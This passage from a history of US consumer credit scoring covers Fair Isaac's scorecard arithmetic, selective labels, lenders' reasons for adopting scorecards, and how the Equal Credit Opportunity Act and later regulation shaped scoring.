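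With the accounts sorted, the analyst could compare the two groups much as Durand had. Suppose home owners held 90 percent of a lender's good accounts and 20 percent of its bad ones. Durand's index would be 70, far above anything he found. Real differences are usually much smaller, but these numbers make the arithmetic easy to follow.

Suppose also that ten applicants repay for every one who defaults, so that 1,100 applicants include 1,000 good ones and 100 bad ones. Then 900 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones own their homes, so the odds of repayment among owners are 45 to 1. The other 100 good applicants and 80 bad ones do not own homes, so their odds are 1.25 to 1. Owning a home multiplies the starting odds of 10 to 1 by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and not owning one multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125.

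A clerk with ten questions to score would have to multiply ten numbers like these. Logarithms avoid this, because adding the logarithms of two numbers has the same effect as multiplying the numbers themselves. The natural logarithm of 4.5 is 1.50, and that of 0.125 is −2.08. The analyst then picks a scale that gives convenient whole numbers. If 20 points are to double the odds, each unit of logarithm is worth 20/ln 2, or about 28.9 points:

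| | Odds multiplied by | Logarithm | Points | Odds of repayment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home owners | 4.5 | 1.50 | +43 | 45 to 1 |
| Others | 0.125 | −2.08 | −60 | 1.25 to 1 |

In the second row, a loss of 60 points halves the odds three times, from 10 to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. The analyst could add 60 points to both answers, giving owners 103 and everyone else 0. Every applicant's total would rise by the same amount, so their ranking would not change, and the clerk would have fewer negative numbers to add.

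This mattered because the clerks had no calculators and had trouble multiplying at the counter. Some copied the points from a laminated table onto paper, while others wrote on a fresh printed table for each applicant. Durand had complained that only trained mathematicians could understand his formulas, but the clerks did not have to understand the statistics, because Fair Isaac had finished that part before the table reached them. Fair Isaac advised lenders to keep the points secret in case applicants changed their answers to get a better score.

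Finally, managers chose the cutoff. If a good loan again earns $100 and a bad one loses $1,000, lending to all 1,100 applicants would earn nothing. Lending only to the home owners would earn $90,000 from the good loans and lose $20,000 on the bad ones, for a profit of $70,000. The lender would turn away 180 people, 100 of whom would have repaid. A manager who did not want to shrink the business could instead choose a cutoff that kept the number of loans the same and reduced defaults, or one that allowed more loans at the old default rate.

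### Why the questions have to be analysed together

An analyst who repeated the home-owner calculation for each question and added up the points could get the odds badly wrong. The total gives the right odds only if the answers are unrelated to each other among good borrowers, and also unrelated among bad ones.

Suppose the application also asks whether the person pays property tax, and all the home owners say yes and everybody else says no. If the lender calculates the points for this question separately, a yes also earns +43 points and a no −60. The owners' apparent odds rise from 45 to 1 to about 200 to 1, and everyone else's fall from 1.25 to 1 to about 1 to 6. But the true odds haven't changed, because the lender has learned nothing new from the second question.

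Most questions overlap less than this, but many still overlap. People who have held a job for a long time, for example, are likely to be older and may well have lived longer at one address. Overlap can also hide a real difference. In Durand's data on used cars, loan length seemed to have little to do with repossession. But buyers of cheap cars were much more likely to lose them, and lenders gave long loans only on expensive cars. Durand expected that longer loans would prove riskier among cars of similar price.

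The remedy is to estimate all the points together. One early method, discriminant analysis, finds the weights that put the totals of good and bad accounts as far apart as possible, relative to the spread within each group. The 43 points would then be divided between the questions about home ownership and property tax.

Careful weighting did not always help much. In an early study of a finance company's applications, Myers and a colleague found that giving every useful item the same weight worked as well as discriminant analysis. A variation on discriminant analysis did better among the lowest scores, where a lender could avoid the most losses while refusing the fewest good customers. For that company, at least, most of the benefit seems to have come from choosing the right questions, so a fairly crude scorecard could provide it.

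### The applicants missing from the files

Fair Isaac took its outcomes from people who had been given credit, but lenders wanted to use the scorecard on every applicant. Better statistics could not fix this problem, which is called selective labels. Durand had warned about it in 1941. His data left out the applicants lenders had already rejected as undesirable, so he considered his formulas useful only for rejecting more applicants after the lender had made its usual selection.

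An example shows how ignoring his warning could go wrong. Suppose half of the renters who apply to a lender have good personal references. Of these, 5 percent would default, compared with 40 percent of the other half. A loan officer accepts only the renters with good references but never records why. If 5 percent of home owners also default, the files show no difference between owners and renters, so an analyst gives them the same points. A clerk who then scores every renter by this table will accept both halves, and 22.5 percent of them will default. The old process worked partly because the loan officer checked references, which the scorecard left out.

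Lenders try to estimate the missing outcomes for refused applicants, a practice called reject inference. Fair Isaac called its version "augmentation" and added the estimated outcomes to the real ones before building the scorecard. A simple method uses the results of accepted people with similar applications. If 10 percent of them defaulted, the analyst counts each refused applicant as nine-tenths of a good account and one-tenth of a bad one.

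This would not help with the renters, because the accepted and refused ones look the same on paper. The analyst would assume that 5 percent of the refused renters would default, when the true figure is 40 percent. Reject inference is more likely to work when the lender's reason for refusing people appears in the files. If the lender refused everyone with less than a year in a job, and defaults rise steadily as time in a job falls from ten years to one, the analyst can extend the trend to the people refused. The result is still a guess, because the trend might change among people who have just started a job.

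Durand's more direct solution was to lend to some of the people the lender would normally refuse and see whether they repaid. This can be expensive. With the same profit and loss per loan as before, lending to 100 of the renters without good references would cost about $34,000.

### Household Finance and the test of race

Selective labels also limit what we can conclude from a story that former Fair Isaac employees liked to tell. Around 1970, Household Finance's application form had a box where staff circled N for "Negro" or S for "Spanish", or circled nothing. Robert Sanderson, who worked on the project, told Poon that an executive there felt that a black man would not pay as well as a white man, all other things being equal. Isaac suggested looking at the data. His team built two scorecards for a large part of Household's customers, one with race and one without, and got the same results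 from both.

Household had used race in scoring for a time. A Federal Trade Commission official told Congress in 1975 that white applicants might get seven points, applicants of Spanish origin four and black applicants none. Household answered that these points came from an experimental guide it had dropped in 1970, and that the finished version did not include race. It said an independent company had developed the guide, and Poon identifies that company as Fair Isaac.

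Sanderson also said that race predicted repayment if you knew nothing else about a person, but added almost nothing once the scorecard included the other facts. Both can be true because the facts in a scorecard overlap. If black borrowers had on average spent less time in their jobs, a scorecard could take off points for short employment and arrive at much the same totals without using race. Isaac's result therefore contradicted the executive's claim about people who were alike in other ways, but a scorecard without race could still accept black and white applicants at different rates.

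Poon also objects that everyone in the data had already been accepted by Household. If its staff distrusted black applicants, they may have lent only to those who made an especially good impression. Those borrowers might then have repaid as well as white borrowers with similar applications, whether or not black applicants in general would have. The test also could not show how many reliable borrowers Household had turned away because they were black. To find out, the company would have had to lend to some of the people it had refused.

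## Why lenders bought scorecards, 1958 to 1980

After its first sale to American Investment, Fair Isaac spent more than a decade trying to win over other lenders. Poon quotes an internal company history that dates "a noticeable shift to a more positive attitude toward scoring" to about 1972. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), most of the largest lenders used scores by the end of the 1970s, but this doesn't show what share of their lending decisions involved scores. A bank might have scored its card applicants and left car loans to its officers.

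Rosenberger, the analyst who later ran Fair Isaac, told Poon that scoring caught on "simply because it worked". Poon calls this circular, because nobody can know that a tool works in practice until somebody has adopted it. In her account, lenders worried mainly about operating costs, which better prediction of default did little to reduce, so Fair Isaac had to find other reasons for them to buy scorecards.

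### Small loans at a fixed price

Finance companies developed under laws that capped what they could charge. In the early 1900s, wage earners who needed cash often went to loan sharks, who lent at illegal rates or found ways around the law. In one example from New York, a lender paid a worker $34 for part of his future wages and collected $53 in twenty weekly payments. The annual interest rate, with compounding, was 968 percent.

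Reformers at the Russell Sage Foundation, a charity, concluded that bans made matters worse, because honest lenders could not survive on the usual 6 percent a year. A six-month loan of $50 at that rate earned $1.50, which had to help pay for an office, a cashier and a bookkeeper. In 1916 the reformers drafted a model law that let licensed lenders charge 3.5 percent a month on loans under $300 but barred them from adding fees. Thirty-four states had adopted some version of it by 1941.

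The caps stayed the same while wages and rents rose. Poon read the proceedings of an annual trade conference from 1942 to 1960 and found repeated complaints about handling costs. Interviewing an applicant and setting up the records cost as much for a five-dollar loan as for a five-thousand-dollar one. A Cleveland bank calculated that it needed $5.50 from each loan to break even, so it charged at least $7.50. A New Jersey banker put total costs, including reserves for bad debts, at 50 to 70 percent of gross income.

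An officer of National City Bank of New York called credit loss "a minor element, compared with operating costs". The bank lost about 0.3 percent of its average loan balances in 1953. Even in 1934, during the Depression, its direct losses were only $9,321 on some $26 million. Lenders also attributed much of their success in keeping losses low to their own collectors. A Bank of America vice-president said that bankers did not make bad loans but "just let them get that way".

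People who thought like this believed they had mostly solved the problem of spotting likely defaulters, and a tool for doing it was expensive. Former employees told Poon that a scorecard cost about $32,000 in 1976. A small-town bank described in a 1948 trade article made 776 loans a year and cleared about $6,800. Consumer prices more than doubled between those dates, but the scorecard would still have cost such a bank about two years' profit.

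Scorecards also depended on old records, and speakers at the conference were telling lenders to keep as few as possible. One Chicago banker joked that knowing how many customers were left-handed might be interesting, but was little help when one of them skipped to California with his car. Fair Isaac's analysts kept asking lenders to record a few more facts about each applicant. A small lender that wanted a scorecard for a new kind of loan had no past accounts to analyse, so Fair Isaac told it to come back when it had some.

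Fair Isaac also could not tell a lender how much money a scorecard would save. Gerard Scallan, who spent five years there as an analyst, told Poon that he never saw anyone state the benefit in dollars. The company described it in numbers of cases instead. It assumed that 10 percent fewer bad accounts would mean 10 percent less bad debt, and left lenders to work out the effect on profit. Many could not easily do this because they had only a vague idea of their own costs.

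### Saving on credit reports

Fair Isaac's scorecards used facts from the application form and from a credit bureau report, which cost about $1.25 in the mid-1970s. To reduce the number of reports lenders had to buy, Fair Isaac redesigned the card so that the questions from the application form came first. The clerk added up the points for those questions to get a subtotal. If the subtotal was very high, the lender could approve the loan at once, and if it was very low, the lender could refuse. The lender needed to buy a report only for the applicants in between.

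A lender could use the barber's 1977 scorecard to decide which applicants needed a bureau report. His answers on the application form earn 186 points, and the two items from his bureau file take off 3, for a total of 183. A bureau file can add at most 26 points and take off at most 50. If the cutoff is 170, anyone with an application score of 220 or more will pass whatever is in the file, and anyone below 144 will fail. The barber is in between, so the lender has to pay for his report. It could save more by narrowing the middle range, but it would then make some decisions that a report would have changed.

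Reports were $1.25 each, so a lender had to avoid buying 25,600 of them to recover the scorecard's $32,000 cost. Poon does not say what share of applicants a lender could judge without a report. The scorecard would pay for itself after 64,000 applications if that share was 40 percent, or after 128,000 if it was 20 percent.

Large lenders could quickly reach the 64,000 applications needed to justify the price of a scorecard. American Investment had 800 offices, so each needed only 80 applications. Even if the company had paid full price for all seven of its regional scorecards, each office would have needed 560, or about eleven a week for a year. The small-town bank with 776 loans a year would have needed about 41 years to reach 64,000 applications, assuming it refused half its applicants.

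These calculations overstate the scorecard's benefit because they leave out the cost of training clerks and keeping better records. They also assume that the lender had bought a report on every applicant. Former Fair Isaac staff did recall that lenders relied heavily on reports. The Federal Reserve Board also describes credit histories from this period as limited and relatively expensive to obtain.

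A manager could easily check the saving by comparing this month's credit bureau bill with last month's, whereas a fall in bad debt might take a year to appear and might have happened anyway because the economy improved. Lenders could therefore justify buying a scorecard without deciding whether it predicted default better than their staff did. Fair Isaac's executives remembered that the sales pitch led to confrontations with the credit bureaus, which made it harder to reach deals with them later.

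### Control over the branches

Scorecards also appealed to executives who wanted more control over their branches. According to a 1965 handbook for credit managers, credit policy in American business was commonly informal and unwritten. A banker from Scranton, Pennsylvania, warned that when a loan officer died or fell ill, some banks had found that all the credit information was in his head. Executives at large lenders mostly saw totals. If bad debts rose, they could tell the branches to be stricter, but each branch manager decided what that meant.

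With a scorecard, head office could send out a new cutoff instead. Poon describes a scale from the 1970s on which applicants who scored 200 to 219 might have 10 to 1 odds of repaying, and those who scored 220 to 239 might have 20 to 1 odds. An executive who raised the cutoff from 200 to 220 would know which applicants the branches were about to turn away and roughly how many of them would have repaid. The executive could also roughly predict how much work the new cutoff would leave for the collections department.

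Poon thinks this was close to what Fair Isaac intended from the beginning. Operations research, the founders' field, had started as scientific advice to military commanders, and its practitioners wanted to help executives make decisions. She writes that Fair Isaac did not think of the scorecard as a way to replace clerks. The company still describes scoring in similar terms. In Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms*, a FICO vice president says that scoring allowed lenders to make decisions consistently and to monitor how much better those decisions were. From the mid-1970s, consistency also offered some legal protection.

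But the wish for control does not explain why lenders chose statistics, because they already had rules of thumb that anyone could follow. One finance company executive required car buyers to put at least a third down and pay off the rest within 24 months. A retail credit official recommended a second look at anybody whose monthly payments would exceed a quarter of their income. Head office could have imposed rules like these on every branch by memo. Poon herself suspects that the industry, left alone, would have developed systems of rules.

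A scorecard let executives make their standards slightly stricter or looser and estimate the effect. That estimate was useful only if applicants with higher scores repaid more often. An executive who bought a scorecard for control therefore had some reason to care about accuracy too, although a fairly rough ranking might have been enough.

### The credit managers' objections

Department stores began employing credit managers in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries (Kiviat 2019, *Credit Scoring in the United States*). By 1958 these managers belonged to an established profession whose main skill was judging people. *The End of Judgment* (Lauer 2016) treats their opposition to scoring as resistance to the "black boxing" of creditworthiness. A black box is a device whose users can see what it produces but not how. Any clerk could see the points on a scorecard, but neither the clerk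 nor the manager could tell from the card where the points came from.

The managers also had a serious objection to predicting default from an application form. In their experience, repayment depended a great deal on what happened after the loan was made. Honest borrowers fell ill or lost their jobs, and a patient collector who worked out smaller payments with them might still recover the money. National City Bank's slogan was that you can't lose money on an honest man with a job. The form could not show who would lose his job next year or how the bank would treat him if he did.

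Fair Isaac had a partial answer, because it built each scorecard from the lender's own past accounts. If the lender's collectors were good at collecting late payments, fewer of those accounts would have gone bad, and the odds would reflect this. Poon stresses that these early scores measured how likely an applicant was to repay one particular lender. But the odds could become inaccurate if the lender changed its practices, for example by dismissing half its collectors because it expected fewer bad loans.

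Rosenberger remembered a simpler scepticism. He told Poon that lenders had relied on judgment for centuries and that few businesses at the time made much use of numbers outside accounting. Managers may also have wanted to protect their authority, a motive that is hard to tell apart from an honest belief in their judgment.

Research summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute describes a later case of the same problem. Certain public-sector banks with large rural networks once had good reason to let local officers decide on loans, because head offices could not supervise distant branches. The banks kept doing this after communication became easy and credit scores became available, so they did not make the best use of the scores. The researchers suggest that the loan officers may not have wanted to give up their discretion. American lenders that bought scorecards in the 1970s may have had similar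 trouble, in which case the number of buyers overstates how far lenders relied on scores.

### How much prediction mattered

Poon has good evidence of what lenders worried about in the 1950s, but much less evidence of why they bought scorecards in the 1970s. The conference proceedings she used stop in 1960, when Fair Isaac had barely begun selling, and she acknowledges that few documents survive from the company's early meetings with lenders. Her account of the redesigned scorecard rests largely on interviews from 2004 to 2006, in which people who had worked for Fair Isaac recalled events from decades earlier. They could describe the sales pitches they remembered using, but were poorly placed to know what had persuaded the buyers.

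The very low loss figures also come from banks, while Fair Isaac's first customer was a finance company with much higher losses. In 1961 the president of American Investment told the New York Times that its charge-offs (debts it had given up trying to collect) were slightly less than its net profit of $7,130,576. The company had about $203 million in loans outstanding in 1959, so it lost roughly 3.5 percent of its balances a year, more than ten times National City Bank's rate. (Poon gives 2.85 percent, which does not fit these figures.) A scorecard that reduced charge-offs by a tenth would have raised the company's profit by nearly a tenth before tax. The Times article opened with the question of whether a lender could recognise a deadbeat before granting the loan.

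The break-even sum for credit reports can be extended to bad debts. Suppose a lender receives 64,000 applications, accepts half of them and loses $400 on each bad loan. Suppose also that a scorecard prevents one bad loan in ten, the improvement in Scallan's example:

| | Losses like American Investment's | Losses like National City Bank's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of loans that go bad | 3.5% | 0.3% |
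| Bad loans out of 32,000 | 1,120 | 96 |
| Saved by preventing a tenth of them | $44,800 | $3,840 |
| Saved on credit reports | $32,000 | $32,000 |

Better prediction is worth about an eighth as much as the saving on reports for the bank, as Poon's argument would suggest, but more than that saving for the finance company. These round numbers are invented, and the scorecard might have prevented more bad loans than assumed here, or none. But they make it hard to believe that a lender in American Investment's position was indifferent to default.

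Thin margins could also make defaults matter more. The Cleveland bank made $2 on a loan at its minimum charge, so one borrower who took $100 and repaid nothing would wipe out the profit on fifty such loans. The same Cleveland banker told the conference that lending to poor credit risks also added to collections work, which made loans cost much more to handle than expected. A lender that wanted to cut costs therefore had a reason to choose borrowers more carefully.

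Whether bad debt was small depends on how one measures it. Lenders usually reported it as a share of all the money they had lent, but it seems much less trivial as a share of gross revenue. In a footnote, Poon mentions reports that put that share at 6 to 17 percent.

Economists at the time assumed that lenders wanted accuracy. In 1972 the National Commission on Consumer Finance, which Congress had set up, reported that lenders had an obvious interest in telling good risks from bad ones, and that competition forced them to do so as accurately as they could. A lender who turned away good customers would lose them to a rival. The report advised lenders to train their staff better and design effective scoring systems. Five of the commission's six political appointees dissented from parts of the report, mainly because they thought the staff had used econometrics to reach conclusions unfit for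 the real world. *Credit Scoring and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Hsia, 1978) also said that scoring made lending more efficient, and described human judgment as less precise.

The commission's argument explains why a lender would want an accurate scorecard, but not how the lender could tell whether a scorecard was accurate. If a lender's losses fell after it switched to scoring, it could not be sure that scoring was the cause unless it had also let its loan officers keep judging similar applicants for comparison.

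Neither explanation accounts well for the timing. Fair Isaac offered much the same product in 1958 and in 1972, and lenders had always wanted lower costs and fewer bad debts. The growth of credit cards may help explain when attitudes changed. The Federal Reserve Board reports that the use of general-purpose cards more than doubled over the 1970s, largely in place of small instalment loans. Card issuers had to decide on very large numbers of applicants, each of whom would bring in only a little money, so they could not afford many defaults or an experienced officer's time on each application. The Board considers statistical methods necessary for this kind of lending and says they greatly reduced its cost.

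More applications also let a lender recover the price of a scorecard sooner, so the growth of cards fits Poon's argument as well as the economists'. In 1974 Congress also passed a law against discrimination in lending, and credit managers had to start thinking about how to defend their decisions.

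## How equal credit law favoured scoring, 1972 to 1997

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from turning away creditworthy people because of prejudice. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) cites testimony that lenders required single women to have a male co-signer for a mortgage. The original Act banned discrimination based only on sex and marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of rights under consumer credit law.

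The Act gave lenders new reasons to buy scorecards, even though its sponsors wanted lenders to judge applicants as individuals. A scorecard instead treats each applicant like past borrowers who gave the same answers.

### Individual judgment or statistics

In 1972 the National Commission on Consumer Finance expected competition to make lenders accurate and to limit discrimination. Competition is less effective against discrimination when every lender shares what the commission called a "blind spot". If no lender serves divorced women, none has records of how well they repay, so none can see the opportunity in lending to them.

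The commission also thought that lenders should be able to show a valid basis for the weight they gave each fact, instead of relying on intuition or "some ancient rule of thumb". But it declined to recommend a law requiring credit scoring, saying that such a law would be biased against small lenders who could not afford the analysis.

Representative Leonor Sullivan, speaking for the House subcommittee that handled the 1974 bill, wanted lenders to judge applicants on their own creditworthiness rather than on "statistics of loss experience among a class of debtors". The US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal advisory body, told Congress the same year that lenders should not use statistical findings at all when assessing an applicant. Its chairman, Arthur Flemming, said older people deserved individual treatment even if a study found them a slightly worse risk.

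The Civil Rights Commission also advised lenders to apply objective criteria consistently, which is hard to combine with individual treatment. When a loan officer weighs each applicant's circumstances, the decisions are difficult to compare, so an outsider can't easily tell whether they were consistent. A scorecard is consistent because it ignores everything about a person except the answers to about a dozen questions. Poon, whose history follows the hearings in detail, thinks the commission unintentionally gave scoring a foothold.

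Much of the testimony concerned age. Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, told holders of one kind of credit account to stop using it when they turned 63. A retired Mr. Brown of New Jersey answered an invitation to apply for a MasterCharge card but was refused. He and his wife had a retirement income of over $14,000, $50,000 in securities and an apartment they owned outright. They owed $50 to Texaco. Some age limits had little to do with who would repay. Card issuers offered free life insurance to cover the debt, and their insurers would not accept people over 65.

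Lenders could accept a ban on such limits, but several asked Congress to forbid only decisions based "solely" on age, race or religion. The word "solely" would have protected scorecards, which never base a decision on a single fact.

### Montgomery Ward's defence

Montgomery Ward gave the fullest defence of scoring. The retailer made about half of its $3.62 billion in 1974 sales on credit, had been a Fair Isaac customer since 1960, and used 26 scorecards for different parts of the country. Fair Isaac did not testify at these hearings, but Poon recognises its methods and vocabulary in the paper Montgomery Ward submitted.

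Ward's assistant credit manager contrasted scoring with "blackballing", the old practice of refusing everyone in a suspect group. Under scoring, he said, "no single characteristic can be the sole determinant for credit denial". Each fact's weight came from the company's past accounts, he added, and the 26 scorecards allowed about half a trillion combinations of answers.

The store acted only on the total score, so the half trillion combinations did not amount to individual attention. No single characteristic can disqualify every applicant, but one can easily decide the result for somebody near the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff on Household Finance's experimental scorecard, which gave white applicants seven extra points, was 200. A white applicant who scored 203 would get the loan, while a black applicant with the same other answers would score 196 and be turned away. Sheldon Feldman of the Federal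 Trade Commission warned Congress about this kind of case, which a ban on decisions based "solely" on race would have allowed.

Ward's said it did not use race, but it asked Congress to let it keep using age and marital status. Congress refused to exempt scoring from the Act, although it made a limited exception for age.

### Bill Fair's case against the bans

Bill Fair, the co-founder of Fair Isaac, testified in 1978 at Senate hearings on a bill to stop card issuers from refusing people because of where they lived. He said lenders were by then using scoring for 20 to 30 percent of the tens of millions of credit decisions they made each year. He argued that leaving a predictive fact out of a scorecard makes lenders accept more people who default and turn away more who would have repaid, and he considered those mistakes the unfairness. Senator Levin asked whether Fair should be allowed to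 consider race. "That is correct," said Fair, and he gave the same answer for religion, sex, age, marital status and ethnic origin.

A ban on considering sex can hurt the women it is supposed to protect. Suppose equal numbers of men and women with part-time jobs apply for loans, and 20 of every 100 men would default but only 5 of every 100 women. A lender that may not consider sex sees a default rate of 12.5 percent. With the earlier $100 profit on a repaid loan and $1,000 loss on a default, it would lose money on the group, so it will refuse them all. A lender allowed to consider sex would accept the women and make $4,500 on every hundred of them.

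This was a real possibility at the time. In draft rules reprinted in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976), the Federal Reserve Board mentions similar evidence. It had heard that certain lenders could substantially increase credit for women, without reducing credit for men, by building separate scorecards for each sex.

Fair did not object to helping particular groups, but he wanted Congress to do it openly. "If you want to favor blacks, women, divorcees, older, younger people, say so," he told the senators, so that people could observe and measure it. If Congress asked lenders to raise their acceptance rate for women by 1 percent, or by 10 percent, they would know what was required and comply. A lender could meet such a target by lowering the cutoff for women, and could use its scorecard to estimate the extra defaults.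 Congress did not take up the idea, which Poon suggests was either politically impossible or not understood.

Fair's argument depends on equating fairness with accuracy. Flemming would have answered that someone refused because of her age has a complaint even if age predicts default. The argument is also weaker for race than for sex, at least on the evidence from Fair's own company. Earl Isaac's test at Household suggests that a ban on using race would barely have reduced the accuracy of that lender's scoring.

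Poon raises a different objection, that a scorecard repeats the discrimination in the records it is built from. This is only partly true, because a scorecard predicts repayment and does not copy loan officers' past decisions. If those officers had accepted only exceptionally reliable black applicants, as Household's staff may have done, a scorecard that used race might have given black applicants extra points.

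But discrimination can still affect a scorecard that leaves race out. If employers were quicker to dismiss black workers, a scorecard that rewarded long employment would put those workers at a disadvantage when they applied for loans. If collectors were more patient with white borrowers, more of the black borrowers' late accounts would have been marked as bad, and the scorecard would have given fewer points for any characteristics common among those borrowers. Poon quotes a 1995 article in which Fair Isaac said that nobody should expect equal approval rates while income, property, employment and education remained unequal.

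### The standard for a sound scorecard

The Federal Reserve Board wrote Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act. The first version took effect in October 1975 and a revised one in March 1977. The rules barred lenders from counting the prohibited characteristics against applicants, whether a person or a scorecard made the decision.

For age, however, the amended Act gave scorecards more freedom than loan officers. The Act, as reproduced by the FDIC, another federal bank regulator, lets lenders use "any empirically derived credit system which considers age" if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". A loan officer could consider age only to help assess something else, such as whether a short employment history was normal for someone so young, but a sound scorecard could give points for age itself, as long as it did not penalise older applicants for their age. Under the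 Board's 1976 draft, a 70-year-old had to get at least as many points for age as someone in any other age group.

Regulation B also defines when a scorecard is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The scorecard must use data "derived from an empirical comparison of sample groups" or the whole population of fairly recent applicants, both those who proved creditworthy and those who did not. The lender or the scorecard's supplier must validate it by accepted statistical methods. It must then be retested periodically and adjusted if it no longer predicts well.

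The 1976 draft was more specific about validation, requiring a test on past applicants whose records had not been used to build the scorecard. A lender with 2,000 old accounts might build the scorecard from 1,500 of them and then check whether it separated good accounts from bad among the other 500. Because this is a test of accuracy, it counts against the claim that scoring spread without anyone asking for proof.

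The draft required a statistically significant relation to credit risk but set no minimum for how well a scorecard had to predict. In a sample of 10,000 good and 10,000 bad accounts, a characteristic found in 50 percent of the good accounts and 52 percent of the bad ones would be statistically significant, yet it would rate only 2 on Durand's scale from 0 to 100. Lenders also did not have to show that a scorecard predicted better than their loan officers, and they still had no repayment records for the people they had refused.

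A lender could legally use a scorecard that failed the standard, but Regulation B classed it as a judgmental system, so the lender could not give points for age. The Board required no statistical proof for judgment by loan officers.

Some lenders tested their scorecards, which they would have had little reason to do if they had bought scoring only as legal cover. A senior vice president of Republic Bank of Dallas told Congress of his "amazement" that the system designed for the bank's credit card failed to separate good accounts from bad in its check-credit business, which let customers borrow by writing special cheques. He concluded that the bank needed a separate system for each kind of loan.

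### Reasons for refusal and the effects test

The law also required lenders to explain refusals. Under the 1976 draft, a lender that refused an applicant had to send a notice, normally within 30 days, with specific reasons or instructions for getting them. Lenders with no more than 150 applications a year could give the notice orally. Lenders also had to keep their records for 25 months, up from 15.

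A manager who had turned the barber down on a general impression would have had to put that impression into words, and might have had to explain why another customer with the same failing got a loan. A scorecard made giving a reason easier. If the cutoff was 190, the barber's 183 points left him seven short. A clean credit bureau file would have earned him 29 more points, so the bank could give the bad mark on his file as the reason.

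Even accurate reasons for refusing credit could cause offence. Poon reports that the 1978 bill on which Fair testified was a response to an offensive reason code that Fair Isaac had designed for refusal notices. Since the bill was about geography, the reason given was presumably that the applicant lived in the wrong place.

Congress also wanted courts to apply the effects test, or disparate impact test, which they had developed in cases about hiring and promotion. It covers practices that look neutral but exclude a larger share of a protected group than of other people. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who rents, and as a result accepts 70 percent of white applicants but only 40 percent of black applicants. A refused applicant can start a case by proving this gap. The lender must then show that renting has a "manifest relationship" to creditworthiness. Even if the lender shows this, the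 applicant can win by showing that a less discriminatory method would have served the lender just as well.

Lenders that used scoring were well prepared to defend themselves, because they had already compared their good and bad accounts. David Hsia, a lawyer on the Board's staff, recommended letting lenders answer a claim with statistics linking default to the facts they used. He also observed that scoring let lenders measure borrowers' performance much more precisely than employers could measure performance at work. While working out how the law should treat scoring, he had consulted Fair Isaac, the main seller of scorecards, to learn how it worked, and he visited the company in June 1977. Hsia still thought scoring could be challenged, and wrote that almost everything about how it fitted with the Act was unsettled.

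Applicants were much less well prepared. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally stopped lenders from asking about race, so nobody had the figures that would reveal a gap like the one between 70 and 40 percent. As of 2022, according to Kumar and colleagues, nobody had successfully challenged credit scores under the effects test. They also point to regulators' generous view of what counts as a business justification, and to lenders' argument that scores gave minority applicants more credit than other methods would. The lack of successful challenges is therefore weak evidence on whether scores had discriminatory effects. The rules may have changed since 2022, as the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B) Proposed Rule* (2025) opposed planned revisions.

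### Scores as a legal defence

Bankers heard about the legal advantages of scoring almost immediately. In 1976 the lawyer Roland Brandel told readers of *Banking*, a magazine published by the American Bankers Association, that if they made many consumer loans without scoring, they "had better start doing so – fast, and well". He called traditional subjective methods "invitations to costly lawsuits", and said the same of scoring systems that had not been designed scientifically. A banker who wanted to avoid lawsuits could follow this advice without believing that a scorecard would reduce bad debts.

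The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, later explained why scores were easier to defend. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), its guidance for banks and their examiners, the OCC wrote that if a bank lends on scores alone, two applicants with different scores are not "similarly situated" in their creditworthiness. The bank may therefore give them different answers without committing disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse on a prohibited ground.

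Suppose a loan officer refuses a black applicant and accepts a white one with a slightly lower income, saying that the white applicant had a steadier job. An examiner has to decide whether the officer would have cared as much about the job if the applicants' races had been reversed, which is very hard to know. If the black applicant scored 183, the white applicant scored 195 and the cutoff was 190, the examiner can check the arithmetic instead. Whether the points themselves had a discriminatory effect is a separate question for the effects test.

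A bank lost much of this protection if its staff made exceptions. The OCC told examiners to look particularly at overrides, meaning decisions that go against the score. If 1,000 applicants score below the cutoff and the bank accepts 50 of them, the OCC calls this a low-side override rate of 5 percent. Examiners might compare those 50 with minority applicants who had similar scores but were refused. A bank could defend an override if, for example, the applicant kept large deposits there, but it would find it harder to explain one based on "gut feeling", which was one of the OCC's categories.

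A bank that scored only some loan applications also risked treating similar borrowers differently. One bank planned to score applications made over the internet while its staff went on judging those made by phone, by post or in person. The OCC did not object, but warned the bank in a letter that some such differences were inevitable. The bank was already planning to move its other consumer loans to scoring, and the warning gave it another reason to do so.

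The 1997 guidance was also lenient about the variables in a scorecard. The OCC would accept a variable as justified if it was statistically related to loan performance and had an understandable connection to creditworthiness. It would look closely at any bank that replaced or reweighted a variable that its vendor had found predictive. A bank that suspected a variable of hurting minority applicants might therefore have felt safer leaving the vendor's scorecard alone. Still, the OCC told banks to avoid variables that hardly affected the total score but significantly disadvantaged a protected group.

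The OCC wanted scorecards to be accurate as well as fair, so it expected banks to compare predicted and actual results regularly. A scorecard might stop working as the economy or the applicants changed. Its examiners had found bank staff who were not trained to monitor their scorecards, and banks using scorecards for loans or regions they were not designed for. The OCC did not say in its guidance how common these problems were, but twenty years after Regulation B set its standard, at least some banks were relying on scorecards they could not properly check.

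A scorecard could pass its checks and still be far off in estimating the level of risk. In one OCC example, applicants who score 200 used to produce 60 good accounts for every bad one and now produce only 30. The share of bad accounts has roughly doubled, from 1.6 to 3.2 percent. The scorecard still counts as valid because applicants with higher scores remain better risks than those with lower scores.

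### Law, competition and the price of a scorecard

Scholars disagree about how much the law helped scoring spread. The sociologist Donncha Marron argues that the state gave scoring official approval through the equal credit legislation. The economists Gregory Elliehausen and Thomas Durkin call the Act a monument to principles, since competition was already pushing lenders towards statistics and away from prejudice. Poon rejects both views. Congress never required scoring, and it imposed the bans over the objections of scoring's main users. But she argues that once lenders had to prove they were consistent, they could treat the price of a scorecard as a necessary cost of complying with the law.

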